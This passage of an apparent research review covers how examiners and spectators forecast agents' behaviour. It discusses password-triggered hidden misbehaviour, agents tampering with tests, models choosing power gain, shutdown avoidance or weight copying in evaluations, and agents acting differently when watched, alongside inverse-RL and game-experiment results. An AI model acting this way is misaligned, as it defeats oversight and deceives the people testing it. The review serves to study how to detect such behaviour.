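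The method stays efficient for larger machines because every rejected hypothesis reveals at least one new state. For a machine with m states and k possible inputs, the lecture note's bounds are at most m equivalence queries and about m²(1 + k) + m log₂ n membership queries, where n is the length of the longest counterexample. The hardness that Gold found disappears because the learner can request data instead of relying on whatever it is given. Engineers use the same idea to reconstruct software from its responses, and according to the overview article *Model Learning*, the most efficient algorithms in use follow Angluin's approach.

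### Passwords

The weak point is that the teacher must answer equivalence queries, which nobody can do for a real agent without already knowing its rule. An examiner therefore has to look for counterexamples by trial and error.

Suppose agent C behaves well unless its task contains a particular n-bit password. Each failed trial rules out only one of the 2ⁿ possible passwords and gives no hint of whether the guess was close. Finding a 20-bit password can take about a million trials, and finding a 40-bit password can take 1.1 trillion, or about 35 years at a thousand trials a second. Yet an automaton needs only 42 states to recognise a 40-bit password. Angluin's method would learn this automaton quickly if the teacher supplied the password as a counterexample. Without the teacher, the examiner would probably never reject the first hypothesis, that the agent always behaves well.

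Here a spectator may do better. If some users know the password and type it in, the logs will contain it along with the agent's reaction. Records of real use contain inputs that a tester might never think to try. For agent B the tester has the advantage, because a tester who thinks of simulating two failures needs only one trial, while a spectator might wait for months. Who learns about an unusual action first depends on whether its trigger is easier to guess or to wait for.

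### What 300 quiet runs show

Random testing can partly replace the teacher. Angluin showed that a learner can check a hypothesis against randomly drawn inputs instead of asking for a counterexample. The result will probably be right about most inputs drawn the same way, but the guarantee is weaker because it allows errors on rare inputs.

If an agent tampers with the tests in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no tampering in 300 runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is about 0.99%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean record would be less than 5% likely, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 1%. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs, so lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 of them.

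An agent with a clean record can therefore still misbehave many times later. An agent that tampers once in a thousand runs has a 74% chance of completing 300 runs without tampering, and would then tamper about a hundred times in the next 100,000. The runs also have to be independent. Three hundred steps from ten runs on the same project provide much less evidence than 300 separate runs, because steps in the same run share the same task, files and earlier mistakes.

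The bound applies only if future inputs resemble past ones. Three hundred clean runs of agent B on well-kept projects are good evidence of how it will behave on similar projects, but the same agent could tamper in every run on a project whose tests often fail twice in a row. More runs on well-kept projects would tighten the bound, but it still wouldn't apply to that project.

### Extrapolating to events nobody has seen

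A run without the event may still have come close to it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such near misses to forecast how a model will behave across many more prompts than they tested. For each prompt they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response shows the behaviour. Two prompts might both get a harmless response on the first try, even though one has a 1 in 200 chance of producing a harmful response and the other a 1 in 100,000 chance.

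They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that for the highest scores

log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

which is a straight line. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in a small sample, then extend the line to estimate the score that only one prompt in 10,000 or 90,000 would exceed.

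To test this, they had a language model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 orders of magnitude). A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal curve to the whole sample, was off by a factor of about 250 (2.4 orders of magnitude). The main method came within a factor of ten 72% of the time. It underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average absolute errors were below 0.02.

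A second experiment is closer to forecasting actions. The researchers had a language model write 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Under these prompts, the tested model had to choose between two actions, one of which would gain it power, prevent its shutdown or copy its weights elsewhere. In the hardest cases, no system prompt in the small sample made the bad action the more likely choice. Forecasts of the bad action's highest probability in these cases were off by 0.14 on average, a modest improvement on the simpler method's 0.18.

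Jones and colleagues point out that multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does partway through a long task. They also drew the sample and the test prompts from the same source and extrapolated by at most a factor of about a thousand. Real attackers change their prompts when the old ones fail, and an agent may behave differently when it recognises that someone is watching.

The method also belongs to examiners. It needs either the model's output probabilities or many reruns of the same prompt. When the researchers sampled whole answers instead of reading off probabilities, they generated 100 to 500 answers per prompt. A spectator who sees one harmless answer to each of a thousand prompts has a column of a thousand zeros, and no line to extend. (Reruns also provide the labels for some of the trained forecasters that a later section covers.)

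### Why actions do not fix goals

When conditions change, a spectator might try to forecast from the agent's goal instead of its habits. Someone who knows a driver is heading for the airport can predict that the driver will look for a detour if the road closes, even if the road has never closed before. Researchers call the attempt to infer goals from actions inverse reinforcement learning. They assume that the agent chooses actions to maximise a reward, usually counting later rewards somewhat less than earlier ones, and look for a reward function that explains what it did.

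Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) describes the basic difficulty that many reward functions can make the same observed behaviour optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons. If every action earns the same reward, all behaviour is optimal. Doubling all the rewards doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. And two different goals may require the same actions in the situations the spectator saw.

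More data from the same environment can't remove the ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the result for agents that randomise but choose better actions more often, according to a standard formula. Even a spectator who knows such an agent's exact policy can recover its reward only up to changes of the form

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

Here s is the current situation, a the action, s′ the situation that follows, and β the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. Φ can be any bounded function of the situation. The change does not affect behaviour because it adds an amount when the agent reaches a situation and subtracts the same amount when the agent moves on. Over a whole run, the change adds only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting situation, and this is the same for every policy.

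Suppose one agent gets a reward of 1 when a bug is fixed. Let Φ be 1 for "bug fixed" and 0 for everything else. The formula then defines a second agent that gets nothing for the fixed bug and β for making the edit that fixes it. As long as those edits work, the two agents act identically. If someone then changes the project so that edits to the same file no longer affect the running program, the first agent looks for another way to fix the bug, while the second keeps making the edits it was rewarded for.

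Uncertainty about an agent's reward doesn't affect forecasts in the old conditions, because every reward that explains the agent's policy implies the same next action there. A spectator can use any of these rewards or ignore goals altogether. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that an inferred reward also carries over to new starting situations. But it may not carry over if actions have new consequences or the discount factor changes. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), even a small change in the discount factor can be enough to make it fail.

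An agent's actions can leave its beliefs uncertain as well as its goals. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that the spectator knows the agent's goal exactly but not how the agent thinks the world works. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. In the spectator's data, treatment A succeeds for 60% of patients and treatment B for 40%. The AI has learned these effects correctly, so it picks A. It then meets patients who take a second drug that sets their blood pressure to a good level.

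Only 40% of the earlier patients had that blood pressure, and the data don't show how the other 60% would have responded if they had had it. Two models of the disease fit all the observations equally well. In one, A would now succeed for 80% of patients and B for 20%, while in the other, A would succeed for 40% and B for 80%. The spectator can't tell which model the AI has learned, and so can't forecast the AI's choice.

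Bellot and colleagues also work out when a spectator can do better. Sometimes the data rule out at least one action under every model that fits them, and this is more likely if the new condition was already common in the old data. That may be enough for a monitor if the excluded action is the dangerous one. They also prove that no one can tell from behaviour alone whether an AI regards its own decisions as harmful or unfair.

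An examiner can resolve much of this by changing the conditions on purpose. Giving the medical AI one patient who takes the second drug would show which treatment it prefers. For goals, *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that, in its setting, behaviour in a single environment can't identify the reward, but behaviour in several suitably different environments can, up to an added constant. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose the environments. The learner first cycles through all of them to estimate the reward roughly, then keeps choosing the one that should most reduce its remaining uncertainty. It learned an equally transferable reward with as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that the comparison methods needed.

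These results assume that the agent pursues one fixed reward close to optimally, which may not be true of a language model. Where it is roughly true, a spectator can sometimes get the same evidence without an examiner's help. According to the 2022 study of multiple experts, watching one agent adapt to a changing environment would work as well as watching several agents in different environments, provided the one agent's reward stays the same. A short log that covers a change of tools or rules may therefore reveal more about an agent's goal than a long one from stable conditions.

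## Laboratory games in which spectators and players forecast the same moves

Proofs about ideal players don't show whether real people leave unexploited patterns in their play, or whether onlookers notice them. Few experimenters have asked players and spectators to forecast the same moves. In the most direct comparison, by Palfrey and Wang, spectators forecast more accurately than players, though the margin is less certain than it first appears.

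### The same moves, forecast from both sides

The recorded games came from an experiment that Nyarko and Schotter published in 2002. In each round, two players simultaneously chose green or red. The row player earned 6 points if both chose green, 5 if both chose red and 3 if they differed, and the column player earned 8 points minus the row player's score. The row player therefore wanted to match and the column player wanted to differ, much as in matching pennies. In equilibrium, each plays green 40% of the time. The players also stated how likely the opponent was to choose green, and the quadratic rule set their earnings for these forecasts.

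Palfrey and Wang recruited 48 Princeton students as spectators. The students saw the first five rounds of a pair's recorded play and forecast one player's move in round 6. They then learned what both players had done and forecast round 7, and so on up to round 10, before moving to the next pair. A third of the students earned money under the quadratic rule, a third under the logarithmic rule and a third under the improper linear rule. Each group made 560 forecasts, with four students forecasting each of 140 moves. The players had made one forecast for each of these moves.

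| Forecasters | Correlation with actual moves | Calibration slope (standard error) | Average distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectators, quadratic rule | 0.135 | 0.30 (0.09) | 16.4 points |
| Spectators, logarithmic rule | 0.085 | 0.31 (0.15) | 10.2 points |
| Spectators, linear rule | −0.085 | −0.17 (0.06) | 19.4 points |
| Players, quadratic rule | 0.022 | 0.034 (0.15) | 22.2 points |

The calibration slope is the number of points by which the frequency of green rises for each one-point rise in the forecast for green. It is 1 for a perfectly calibrated forecaster and 0 for one whose forecasts are unrelated to the moves. A ten-point rise in the forecasts of spectators under either proper rule went with a rise of about three points in the frequency of green. The same rise in players' forecasts went with a rise of about a third of a point.

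The players were nonetheless more confident. They forecast 50/50 less than 8% of the time, while spectators did so between a quarter and a third of the time. Players put the chance of green at 90% or more on 20 occasions and at 10% or less on 16. Green came up on half of the occasions in each case.

### How much better were the spectators?

Neither the players nor the spectators forecast well. When green and red are about equally common, moving a forecast away from 50% improves the expected quadratic score only if the true frequency moves more than half as far, which means a slope above 0.5. No group came near that. By a rough calculation from the published frequencies, the players' quadratic score averaged a little under 0.70, compared with about 0.73 for spectators who worked under the quadratic rule and about 0.74 for those who worked under the logarithmic rule. Saying 50% every time would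 have scored 0.75. The spectators did better than the players mainly because they were less confident, and only slightly because they knew more.

The column players chose green 55.7% of the time and the row players 42.9%. A forecaster who knew both figures in advance and always gave them as the forecast would have averaged only 0.754. Doing better required finding patterns in the order of the moves.

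The difference in calibration could also be due to chance. The slopes for the quadratic spectators and the players differ by 0.27, which is about 1.5 standard errors if the two samples are independent. If the groups were equally well calibrated, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in eight. The samples share the same moves, so this is only a guide. Palfrey and Wang stress that the spectators' correlation with actual play was significant while the players' was not, but they had four times as many forecasts from each group of spectators as from the players. With only 140 forecasts, a correlation has to reach about 0.17 to be significant, so the spectators' 0.135 would not have been significant either. In the abstract of the 2009 journal version, Palfrey and Wang call the differences in accuracy and calibration significant. The evidence in the working paper is much stronger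 for the difference in confidence, with a gap of more than four standard errors between the players and the quadratic spectators.

Even the 5.8-point gap in confidence between the quadratic spectators and the players may not come from their roles. The quadratic and logarithmic spectators, who were paid under different rules, were 6.2 points apart, a slightly larger gap. A wrong forecast of 90% scored 0.19 under the quadratic rule and slightly less than zero under the logarithmic one, which may have discouraged extreme forecasts. Palfrey and Wang find this explanation incomplete because the logarithmic forecasts were more cautious across almost the whole range.

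The spectators had other advantages. Their ten practice rounds gave them experience of both roles, whereas a player forecasting round 6 had played five rounds. They could also learn how people usually play this game from the seven pairs they watched. After each forecast, they saw what three other students had said about the same move. The comparison uses only the forecasts they made before seeing the others' numbers, but from the second round on they already knew how the others had been thinking. Trimming the players' forecasts to the spectators' range of 10% to 90% removes the difference in range from the calculation, but it doesn't show how the players would have used a scale that stopped at 90%.

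So the experiment gives some reason to prefer a practised spectator's forecast to a player's. It gives weaker evidence that playing causes the difference.

### Do players rationalise their own moves?

Palfrey and Wang suggest that players may be confident because they report forecasts that justify the move they have chosen, whereas spectators have no move to justify. Suppose the row player feels like playing green. Green is the better choice only if the column player's chance of playing green is above 40%, so the row player says the column player is very likely to play green. This forecast reflects the row player's plans and contains no information about the column player's.

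A row player who used the forecast to insure against losses would distort it in the opposite direction, forecasting red after choosing green. Players who usually did this would state forecasts that clashed with their moves. *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs* (Rutström and Wilcox, 2008) reports that Nyarko and Schotter found that players' stated forecasts explained their choices better than forecasts estimated from the opponent's past moves. This counts against insurance as the main explanation. It doesn't establish rationalisation, because players who sincerely held bad forecasts and acted on them would produce the same result.

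Rutström and Wilcox describe another way this could happen, even if players don't care about looking sensible. Much of the thinking behind a move may be unconscious, so a player may notice only an inclination to play green. When asked for a probability, the player has to infer what belief could explain that inclination. The resulting forecast would match the player's own move even though the player was trying to be honest.

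Evidence from other games is less favourable to both ideas. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, whose work Palfrey and Wang discuss, found that players' choices were sometimes inconsistent with their stated forecasts, which should be rare if people make the two match. Offerman, Sonnemans and Schram (1996) found that spectators gave more extreme forecasts than players in a game where group members decide whether to contribute to a common fund. This is the opposite of what we would expect if rationalising made players overconfident in general. Huck and Weizsäcker (2002) asked people to estimate how often others had picked each of two lotteries, and the estimates were too close to 50/50. Whether spectators' forecasts are too extreme or too cautious thus depends on the task, and perhaps on how researchers ask for them.

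Spectators can also misread what they see. In *To know or not to know?* (2015), people could choose whether to look at the payoffs before making a decision that affected someone else. Observers forecast the decisions accurately in most conditions, but they treated looking as a sign of character and expected the people who looked to be unusually selfish, which they were not.

A cleaner test of rationalisation would let a computer pick the player's move while leaving the player's earnings at stake. If the overconfidence disappeared, choosing the move would probably be its cause. If it stayed, the cause would more likely be the money or the distraction of playing.

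### Ninety-one people watching the same recordings

In *Belief formation*, Hyndman, Özbay and colleagues (2012) showed far fewer recordings to more spectators. Ninety-one students at New York University each watched two pairs play for 20 rounds and forecast the moves of one player in each pair. The players had three actions, and each game had a single equilibrium in which neither player randomises. Unlike in matching pennies, a pair could settle on this equilibrium and stay there, and about half of the original pairs had done so. The researchers chose one pair that settled and one that never did from each of two games, here called A and B. In game A, but not in game B, a player can find the equilibrium by repeatedly ruling out actions that are never worth playing.

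Everyone in a session saw the same recordings, so differences between their forecasts came from the spectators themselves. Accuracy is the quadratic score rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A forecast that gives each of the three actions a probability of one third scores 0.667.

| Recording | Average spectator | Best spectator | Simple rule fitted to all spectators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game A, settled in round 6 | 0.820 | 0.925 | 0.882 |
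| Game B, settled in round 17 | 0.656 | 0.807 | 0.714 |
| Game A, never settled | 0.644 | 0.742 | 0.711 |
| Game B, never settled | 0.642 | 0.736 | 0.648 |

The average spectator beat the uniform forecast only in the recording where the player soon began repeating one move. Even there, someone who gave uniform forecasts for six rounds and then always named the repeated move with certainty would have scored 0.90, slightly above what three quarters of the spectators managed. In the other three recordings, about half of the spectators would have earned more by giving uniform forecasts throughout. Hardly anybody did this; 79% of all spectators gave a nearly uniform forecast in two rounds or fewer, and most made at least one forecast with complete certainty.

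Watching for longer helped spectators when the player's moves had a pattern to learn. Their accuracy rose over the 20 rounds in three of the four recordings. In the fourth, where play in game B did not settle, accuracy rose slightly at first and then fell as the player kept moving erratically.

Some spectators were better forecasters than others, and not only by luck, since those who ranked high on one settled recording tended to rank high on the other. The relationship was weaker for the two unsettled recordings and could be chance (p = 0.078). To find out what the good forecasters did differently, Hyndman and colleagues compared the ten most accurate spectators in each recording with the ten least accurate. In both groups, most first forecasts were close to a third for each action, but the groups differed in how they used what they saw.

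The researchers fitted a learning model to the forecasts, which assumes that the spectator pictures a player who is drawn to actions that have paid well, or would have, and who usually picks the most attractive one. The best spectators' forecasts followed this model much more closely than the worst spectators'. The best spectators also reacted faster to new moves. In the unsettled recording of game B, the weight they gave a past round fell to about a tenth one round later, compared with about three quarters for the worst spectators. In both unsettled recordings, the best spectators allowed for a player who often failed to pick the most attractive action, while the worst spectators forecast as though the player nearly always picked it.

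This comparison probably exaggerates the differences between the two groups, since the researchers selected them by their success on the same 20 rounds they analysed. Hyndman and colleagues also warn that the worst spectators may have been following some rule that the model can't represent. There were only four recordings, so a trait that helped here, such as reacting fast, might hurt when predicting a steadier player.

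The recorded players had also stated forecasts in every round and were paid for them under the same quadratic rule. Hyndman and colleagues don't report how accurate those forecasts were, so their experiment shows that forecasting is hard for spectators but doesn't show whether it is harder for players.

### Why the hit rates looked better

*Belief Formation* (Hyndman, Ehrblatt and colleagues, 2008), an earlier paper on the same spectators, judges their forecasts more favorably. It reports hit rates of 78% for the recording that settled early and 54% to 59% for the other three, compared with 33% for uniform forecasts, and concludes that the spectators' forecasts had a fair amount of predictive power. However, in three of the four recordings, their average quadratic score was below that of a uniform forecast.

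Both results can hold because hit rates don't measure overconfidence. In a game with three actions, a spectator might always give 90% to a favourite and 5% to each of the other two. If the favourite comes up 55% of the time, the spectator's hit rate is well above the third expected from random guessing, but their average accuracy is only 0.61.

Hyndman and colleagues also defined a hit generously, counting one whenever the chosen action had received more than a third of the probability. A single forecast could therefore score a hit on either of two actions. A spectator who forecast 45%, 45% and 10% for a player choosing completely at random would have a hit rate of 67%. The benchmark of 33% applies only to people who give exactly uniform forecasts, which these spectators seldom did, so a hit rate of 54% is weak evidence of skill.

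### Pooling the spectators' forecasts

The spectators disagreed a great deal about the same evidence. Hyndman and colleagues measured how often pairs of spectators moved their forecasts in the same direction after seeing the same round. Except in the recording in which play settled early, agreement was often not much above the lowest level their measure allows.

Disagreement of this kind can be useful because errors in different directions partly cancel. For each recording, Hyndman and colleagues fitted one simple rule to all the spectators' forecasts. The rule counts the player's past moves, giving recent ones more weight. It was more accurate than the average spectator in all four recordings. In three of them, it also beat the uniform forecast and between 72% and 85% of the individual spectators. In the unsettled recording of game B, it was less accurate than the uniform forecast and beat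 only 44% of the spectators.

A more complex rule, which also took the players' payoffs into account, described the spectators' forecasts better than the simple rule but predicted the player's moves less accurately. In both recordings of game B, it did worse than a uniform forecast. A rule that reproduces spectators' forecasts more closely also reproduces their mistakes, some of which the simple rule left out.

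This method differs from averaging people's forecasts, although under the quadratic rule the average forecast never scores worse than the forecasters do on average. Suppose two spectators give green a 90% and a 30% chance. If green comes up, they score 0.99 and 0.51, an average of 0.75, while their average forecast of 60% scores 0.84. If red comes up, they score 0.19 and 0.91, an average of 0.55, while the average forecast scores 0.64.

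People who only see each other's forecasts gain less. Palfrey and Wang's students could revise each forecast after learning what the three others in their group had said. They revised between 32% and 57% of the time, depending on the payment rule, and on average the forecasts within a group moved closer together, but accuracy hardly changed. Under the quadratic rule, 19% of the second forecasts were more accurate than the first and 18% were less accurate, and the average squared error fell by only 0.004. The others' forecasts added little new information because everyone had watched the same rounds.

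### When being asked for a forecast changes the player

Comparing spectators with players also assumes that asking players for forecasts doesn't change how they think and act. Rutström and Wilcox tested this with a lopsided version of matching pennies. The row player chose up or down, and the column player chose left or right. Up against left paid the row player $3.80, and down against right paid the row player 20 cents. Otherwise the row player got nothing and the column player got 20 cents.

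Each pair played 36 rounds. Forty pairs made no forecasts. In another 46 pairs, the players guessed the opponent's move before each round, for no reward. In the last 46, they stated a probability for the opponent's move and could earn up to ten cents a round for accuracy. Paid forecasting changed how the row players played. The unpaid guesses had no significant effect, and neither task detectably changed the column players' behaviour.

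To see what had changed, the researchers estimated the row players' starting beliefs from their moves. Row players who made no forecasts began as though the column player had an 89% chance of playing left, but 40% of their opponents did so in the first round. For those who made paid forecasts, the estimated starting belief was 45%, and 35% of opponents played left. The players who made no forecasts took perhaps twenty rounds to catch up. The 89% estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 29 points, but the model as a whole differed significantly between players who made paid forecasts and those who made none.

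Rutström and Wilcox conjecture that the $3.80 prize leads row players to choose up almost automatically, and that having to forecast makes them consider that the opponent has good reason to avoid left. Column players have no such prize, so forecasting would correct their choices less. This would also explain why researchers disagree about the effect. Croson, Nelson, Gächter and Renner, and Erev and colleagues all found that asking for forecasts changed play. Nyarko and Schotter, whose game has no unusually large prize, found no significant change, and neither did Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker or Wilcox and Feltovich. Some of the null results may come from experiments too small or too insensitive to detect a change.

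If the conjecture is right, players who are paid to forecast are better informed than ordinary players, at least early on and in games with a tempting payoff. Comparing spectators with these players would then understate the spectators' advantage over ordinary players. The players in Palfrey and Wang's comparison were paid to forecast, though the effect is probably small in the game they played.

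Players may also know more than they report. Rutström and Wilcox compared the row players' stated forecasts with beliefs estimated from the history of the game. The best of their estimates predicted the row players' own moves significantly better than the stated forecasts did, contrary to Nyarko and Schotter's result. The stated forecasts beat a simpler estimate only at predicting when a player would switch. So Palfrey and Wang measured a gap between what spectators and players report, which may differ from the gap in what they know. They draw a similarly cautious conclusion, that researchers shouldn't take forecasts from people with a stake in the game at face value. The difference between knowledge and reports matters less to someone deciding whom to ask, because that person will have only the reports.

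### Watching games nobody has played before

Palfrey and Wang's spectators had practised the game, and Hyndman and colleagues' spectators could draw on up to 19 earlier rounds. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied spectators with almost no experience of any kind. They invented variants of tic-tac-toe with bigger boards, longer rows, or odd rules, such as making whoever completes a row lose. After 302 people had played some of these games against each other, playing each game once, the researchers showed videos of the matches to a new group.

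This group had 304 participants with usable data, none of whom had ever played the variants. They read the rules and watched a match at two seconds a move. The video stopped near the beginning, in the middle and near the end, and at each stop the spectator had five clicks to divide among the squares where the player should move next. Together they judged 249 positions from 21 games.

Collins and colleagues compared the spectators' clicks with three computer models. The first looks one move ahead and favours squares that extend its own row, block the opponent's or lie near the centre, with some randomness in its choice. The second searches about five moves deep, and the third picks squares at random. The clicks most resembled the one-move model's choices. For most positions, they matched those choices about as closely as one half of the spectators' clicks matched the other half's. They resembled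 the deep-searching model's choices less than they resembled random ones.

The one-move model was also the best of the three at predicting the players' moves. On average, it gave those moves about twice the probability that random choice would. The spectators' clicks, treated as forecasts, predicted the players' moves about as well as this model did. It seems that beginners think about these games in much the same way whether they are playing or watching, so a spectator can forecast a beginner's move by considering what looks good at a glance.

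A stronger player might forecast worse. The deep-searching model often put its probability on a few excellent moves that no beginner would think of. When its search showed that a position was lost, it spread its probability over many squares, because to a perfect player they were all equally bad. The most accurate spectators in the unsettled recordings of Hyndman and colleagues also expected the player to choose imperfectly. In both experiments, good forecasts required an accurate estimate of the player's skill, and overestimating it made forecasts less accurate.

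The wording of the task may have made the spectators' forecasts less accurate. They marked where the player should move, so a spectator who noticed a winning square had reason to click on it even if they suspected the player would miss it. People did miss such squares on crowded boards. Collins and colleagues did not ask the players to forecast their opponents' moves, so nobody knows whether a beginner playing the game would have forecast these moves less well than a beginner watching the video.

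## Other experiments with people: learning by watching, self-forecasts and overhearing

Psychologists and economists have also compared participants with spectators in other ways. Some asked whether people learn a task by watching it, and others whether outsiders can forecast a person's behaviour as well as that person can. Participants do better on some tasks and spectators on others, and the reasons are relevant to forecasting even when an experiment measured something else.

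### Learning a task over someone's shoulder

In *Learning by not doing* (Merlo and Schotter, 2003), one student, the doer, sat at a computer while another, the observer, watched over the doer's shoulder. In each of 75 rounds, the doer chose a number from 0 to 100 and played against the computer, which always chose 37. The computer then added a separate random number between −40 and 40 to each choice. The doer received 29 francs, an experimental currency, for having the higher total and 17.2 francs otherwise. Either way, the doer paid the square of the chosen number divided by 500.

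Choosing a higher number, e, makes winning more likely but costs more. Near 37, raising e by one adds 1/80 to the chance of winning, which is worth (29 − 17.2)/80 = 0.1475 francs, and raises the cost by about 2e/500 francs. The gain equals the added cost when e is about 37, so that is the best choice. Few people could work this out in their heads, and most would have to learn it from the results.

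After the 75 rounds, the doers learned that they would play once more, for 75 times the stakes. The observers had already left the room. After the doers had gone, the observers came back and made the same choice for the same stakes. Both members of a pair had seen the same 75 results, and the observer had not been allowed to talk to the doer or react.

Across 31 pairs, the observers' median choice was 37 and the doers' was 50. The observer chose the more profitable number in 18 pairs and the less profitable one in 10, and the other three pairs tied (one-tailed p = 0.093). Most of these differences had little effect on earnings, because the expected payoff hardly changes near the best number. Choosing 50 earns 20.14 francs on average, compared with 20.36 for 37. Large mistakes cost more, and doers made more of them. Nine doers chose 65 or higher, compared with five observers.

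The observers had an advantage because they knew from the start that what they saw would matter later, and the doers didn't. Merlo and Schotter therefore ran a second experiment with 35 new pairs and told both sides that a related task would follow. In a third, with 27 pairs, they paid observers as much as the doers earned in the 75 rounds, in case doers cared less about the final choice because they had already earned money.

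| Experiment | Doers' median | Observers' median | Observer chose better | Doer chose better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 37 | 18 pairs | 10 pairs |
| Both sides warned | 44 | 42 | 18 pairs | 10 pairs |
| Both sides paid | 49 | 45 | 17 pairs | 8 pairs |

No single experiment gives strong evidence, but across all three, the observers did better in 53 of the 81 pairs in which the two choices differed in value. If neither role had an advantage, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 130. The medians are less impressive, because the observers' median equaled the best number only in the original experiment and was just a few points closer to it than the doers' in the other two.

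Merlo and Schotter suggest that a small payment after every round leads doers to react to the latest result instead of working out how the payoffs depend on the number. A doer who keeps choosing high numbers also learns nothing about how well lower ones would pay. Observers have no results of their own to react to, so they may find it easier to imagine what other numbers would have earned. The experiments didn't test this explanation directly, and observers sometimes repeated the mistakes they had watched. In the original experiment, nine observers had watched doers who chose 65 or higher in the final round, and four of those observers also chose 65 or higher.

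Observers did much better when the doer they watched was good at the task. Merlo and Schotter divided the doers into those who earned more than the median over the 75 rounds and those who earned less. Observers of the better doers missed the best number by a median of 3, and observers of the worse doers missed it by 27. The researchers had paired people at random, so the two groups of observers should have been equally able. The better doers' own median error was 13.5 and the worse doers' was 32, so people who watched a poor doer were almost as far off as the doer.

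The final choice measured how well people had learned the task, not how well they could forecast another person. An observer who watches someone choose 70 in every round can confidently forecast another 70 and still choose 37 on their own turn. Merlo and Schotter never asked the observers to guess the doer's next number. They found that the final choices of doers and observers were only loosely related, with correlations of 0.39, 0.21 and 0.56 in the three experiments. An observer who assumed that the doer would choose the same number they would choose themselves would often have been far off. In one pair, the observer chose 37 and the doer chose 100.

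### Confidence without skill

Watching can also make people think they have learned something when they haven't. *Easier Seen Than Done* (Kardas and O'Brien, 2018) reports six experiments with 2,225 people. In three of them, people watched a short video of someone performing a skill well, either once or 20 times in a row, and then forecast how well they would do on a single attempt. In the dart-throwing experiment, one group made the forecasts and another threw the darts. In the other two, the same people did both.

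| Skill | Forecast after 1 viewing | Forecast after 20 | Result after 1 viewing | Result after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing a dart (0 to 100 points) | 34.2 | 43.6 | 26.8 | 21.2 |
| Moonwalking (rated 1 to 10) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Tracing a maze with reversed controls (0 to 100%) | 56.4 | 67.8 | 48.1 | 49.2 |

In all three experiments, people's forecasts rose significantly with more viewings, but their results didn't. People forecast their moonwalking about correctly after one viewing but overestimated it by more than a point after 20.

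Watching seems to have made people confident because they could follow each step. People who saw someone pull a tablecloth from under a set of dishes 20 times rated their own chances of doing it at 3.9 out of 7, compared with 3.1 after one viewing. Spending the same extra time on written instructions made no significant difference. The effect of repeated viewing shrank, and was no longer significant, when the researchers cropped the video to hide the performer but still showed the trick succeeding. In the last experiment, people watched someone juggle bowling pins and then held the pins for a minute without juggling. Their rating of how much they had learned fell from 3.1 to 2.2 out of 7. It barely changed for people who instead wrote an explanation of the juggling or read the pins' exact size and weight.

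These results are compatible with Merlo and Schotter's. Their observers saw 75 different rounds, including bad choices and their consequences, whereas Kardas and O'Brien's viewers saw the same success repeatedly and probably learned little new after the first few viewings. The skills Kardas and O'Brien studied were also physical, and Merlo and Schotter write that nobody should expect to fly a plane after watching from the cockpit.

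Kardas and O'Brien also didn't ask viewers to forecast what the person in the video would do. Anyone who had seen the clip 20 times could have said exactly what would happen next. Viewers' mistake was thinking they could carry out the steps because they knew them. A spectator of an agent might make a similar mistake by rereading a few familiar logs and becoming confident about situations the logs don't cover. Checking each forecast against what happens next should help, as Palfrey and Wang's spectators could after every round.

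### Forecasting oneself

People forecasting their own behaviour know their plans, moods and history, and most people think this makes them the best judges. In *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, Vazire and Mehl (2008) asked 61 people to rate how accurately we can judge how often we do each of 25 everyday things, and how often others we know well do them. On average, they rated self-knowledge higher for all 25, though the ratings for laughing were practically equal.

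This belief is wrong for generous behaviour. *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (Epley and Dunning, 2000) reports several studies in which people overestimated how likely they were to act generously but predicted other people's behaviour considerably more accurately. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) gives figures for two generous acts and for voting.

| Behaviour | Said they would | Forecast for others | Actually did |
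|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for a cancer charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Voting in a presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |

The forecasts for others were also too high, but by much less. If we used the daffodil figures as the probability that each student would buy one, the 83% forecast would have a quadratic score of 0.59. The 56% forecast would score 0.74, slightly below the 0.75 for saying 50% every time. In the prisoner's dilemma, the forecast for others would score 0.76, slightly above 50/50.

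People's forecasts can overestimate a group's turnout and still distinguish those who will vote from those who won't. By this measure, people predicted their own voting about as well as others did. In one of the voting studies, people's forecasts of their own voting correlated at 0.51 with whether they voted. Forecasts by other students, who knew only five facts about each person's view of the election, correlated at 0.48, so everything else people knew about themselves barely improved their forecasts.

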